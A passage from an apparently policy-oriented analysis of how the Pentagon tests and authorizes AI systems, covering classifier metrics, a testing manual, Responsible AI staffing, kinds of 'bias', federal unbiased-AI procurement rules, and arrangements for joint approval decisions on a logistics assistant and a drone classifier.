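where TP counts correct reports, FP false alarms and FN missed vehicles. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures contain a vehicle, and the classifier reports 90 vehicles, 72 of them real. It is right about 95 percent of the pictures, with a precision of 80 percent, but its recall is only 72 percent. A classifier that never reported a vehicle would still be right 90 percent of the time, so an official who sees only the accuracy figure could be badly misled.

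Testers must also keep an independent set of data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data, such as the snow pictures. Plans must include a way to detect drift promptly, and the program manager must decide in advance what will trigger a new test after fielding.

These testers already do some of the security official's work. The manual requires live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack, to include data poisoning, evasion and extraction. The glossary, however, defines extraction as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, which describes an ordinary use of AI rather than an attack.

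The manual doesn't apply to generative AI, so it covers the drone classifier but not the logistics assistant. The Pentagon said it would extend the manual once test procedures for generative AI matured. GAO reported that as of March 2026 the department planned to revise its weapon test policies by the end of the year. A separate manual, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), covers cybersecurity testing during development.

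The test organizations have also lost staff. As a result, weapons reached troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026), an article on a GAO report. In August, the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports. It says the cuts to its independent testing office will save money, while critics expect costly mistakes, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). An authorizing official who relies on the testers should therefore find out whether they had enough time and staff to do the test.

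### Responsible AI

The Pentagon's other route is "Responsible AI", its program for applying five ethical principles, which are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The program's toolkit takes a project team through assessments from design to use and helps it record the results, according to *US Dept Defense Responsible Artificial Intelligence Toolkit*. Unlike the testing manual, it could cover the logistics assistant.

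Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office behind the program had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts as of February 2026. That month, the department counted 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of the same GAO report. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to define how the council works and to address the staffing needs.

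The Department of War has also changed what it means by responsible AI. In its January 2026 AI strategy, it described the new approach as "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" (Department of War, 2026). It called for models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. Neither demand addresses how often a model is wrong. The department also directed CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, which presumably includes the toolkit.

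The testing manual doesn't apply to the logistics assistant, and the responsible-AI office may have nobody to spare. The authorizing official could be the only person outside the project who has to approve the assistant.

### What "bias" means

An official who finds "bias" in a test report needs to know which of three things the tester measured:

| Meaning | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
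| Statistical error in one direction | A model predicts generator failures ten days too late on average | Compare predictions with actual failures |
| Unequal error between groups | A hiring model rejects more qualified women than qualified men | Compare error rates by group |
| Political slant | A chatbot treats similar questions about two parties differently | Ask matched pairs of questions |

Statistical bias is the average of the prediction minus the true value. It differs from variance, which measures how widely the predictions scatter, and the two add up to the average squared error:

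mean squared error = bias² + variance

A model that is consistently ten days late has a large bias, but engineers can correct it by subtracting ten days, which wouldn't work for random scatter. The testing manual probably uses "bias" in this sense in its instruction for testers to track a model's "bias, variance, and instability".

Unequal error matters most when a model judges people, as in NIST's example of screening resumes. The testing manual defines "equitable" AI as fair and unbiased without saying how to measure it, and reasonable measures can conflict. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 are qualified in the first but only 20 in the second. The model passes 80 percent of qualified applicants and 10 percent of unqualified ones in both groups, so it treats equally qualified people alike. But 89 percent of the 45 people it passes in the first group are qualified,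 compared with 67 percent of the 24 it passes in the second. To make those percentages equal, the agency would have to accept different error rates for the two groups, and its leaders and lawyers should make that choice rather than a security official.

The third meaning comes from federal purchasing policy. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 requires the language models that agencies buy to meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to write the principles into contracts. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, user guides, and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for the results of bias tests. The policy exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them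 where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless the White House budget office extends it.

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Pentagon issued contract templates for this policy on 20 October 2026. Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department may adapt the wording to the risk of a particular purchase.

Truth-seeking matters for an assistant that helps a mechanic fix a leaking pump, although political neutrality has little bearing on that work. The policy requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. If a supplier's bulletin and the official manual give different torque settings, the assistant should tell the mechanic that the settings differ. This warning would help whether the bulletin contained a typing error or an attack.

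The paperwork could also help with security. Besides the documents it must request, an agency may ask how the vendor trained the model, whether any training took place abroad, and what a reseller changed. The security package needs the training history anyway, so the command could request the information once for both the contracting officer and the assessor.

### The case for one decision

The authorizing official accepts risk to the mission, and a wrong torque setting threatens the mission whatever caused it. An official who considers only attacks could approve an assistant that resists every prompt injection but gives bad advice when no one is attacking it.

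A single decision-maker could also make trade-offs like the one about painted trucks. If the security office and the testers each approve their own half, neither has to decide whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy. A single decision would also keep the offices from passing a drifting model back and forth while mechanics keep using it.

### The case against it

Most security officials lack the expertise to judge reliability, robustness and bias. An assessor who is still learning how prompt injection works isn't well placed to judge a generator diagnosis or a radar classifier. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also points out that good scores on technical measures may not correspond directly to performance in operations, so it wants program offices to work out the measures with testers and operators early on.

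A broader review would also take longer. The Pentagon's strategy lists both testing and ATOs among its "blockers" and states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Expanding the ATO to cover performance could give the department another reason to cut the whole process short.

The most serious objection is probably that including accuracy in the authorization would weaken accountability. If the authorizing official signed for accuracy, the program manager could later answer a complaint about bad advice by pointing to the signature. The people who chose the model and know the generators would then have less reason to test it thoroughly.

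### Workable arrangements

| Arrangement | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions, with test results for information | Each office does what it knows | Nobody may have set a pass mark |
| No ATO without a passed performance test | The official gets a clear answer without having to judge the model | Somebody else has to set a sensible standard |
| Joint decision by the authorizing official and the mission owner | They have to settle trade-offs together | Slower, and each may rely on the other |
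| One official decides everything | One person sees the whole risk | Few people have the expertise |

The second arrangement would suit the logistics assistant. The maintenance chief would set the standard before testing, for example at least 190 correct answers out of 200 and no dangerous torque settings. Someone outside the contractor's team would run the test and sign a result naming the exact model version. The command could put the standard in its security plan under SA-15(1), so that an assessor would have to check that the test was run. The assessment team that Congress created in section 1533 may later supply better standards.

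The mission owner and the security official need to decide on the drone classifier together, because missing or misidentifying a vehicle could get people killed, and the defense against painted trucks may make the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. The mission owner would say how many misses the unit can tolerate, and the security official would estimate how likely the enemy is to try paint. Both would compare the results for ordinary and altered pictures before signing.

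Either arrangement also needs a rule for what to do if performance falls after approval. If the assistant's nightly score dropped below the standard, the maintenance chief could limit it to quoting the manuals without waiting for investigators to decide whether an attack caused the drop.
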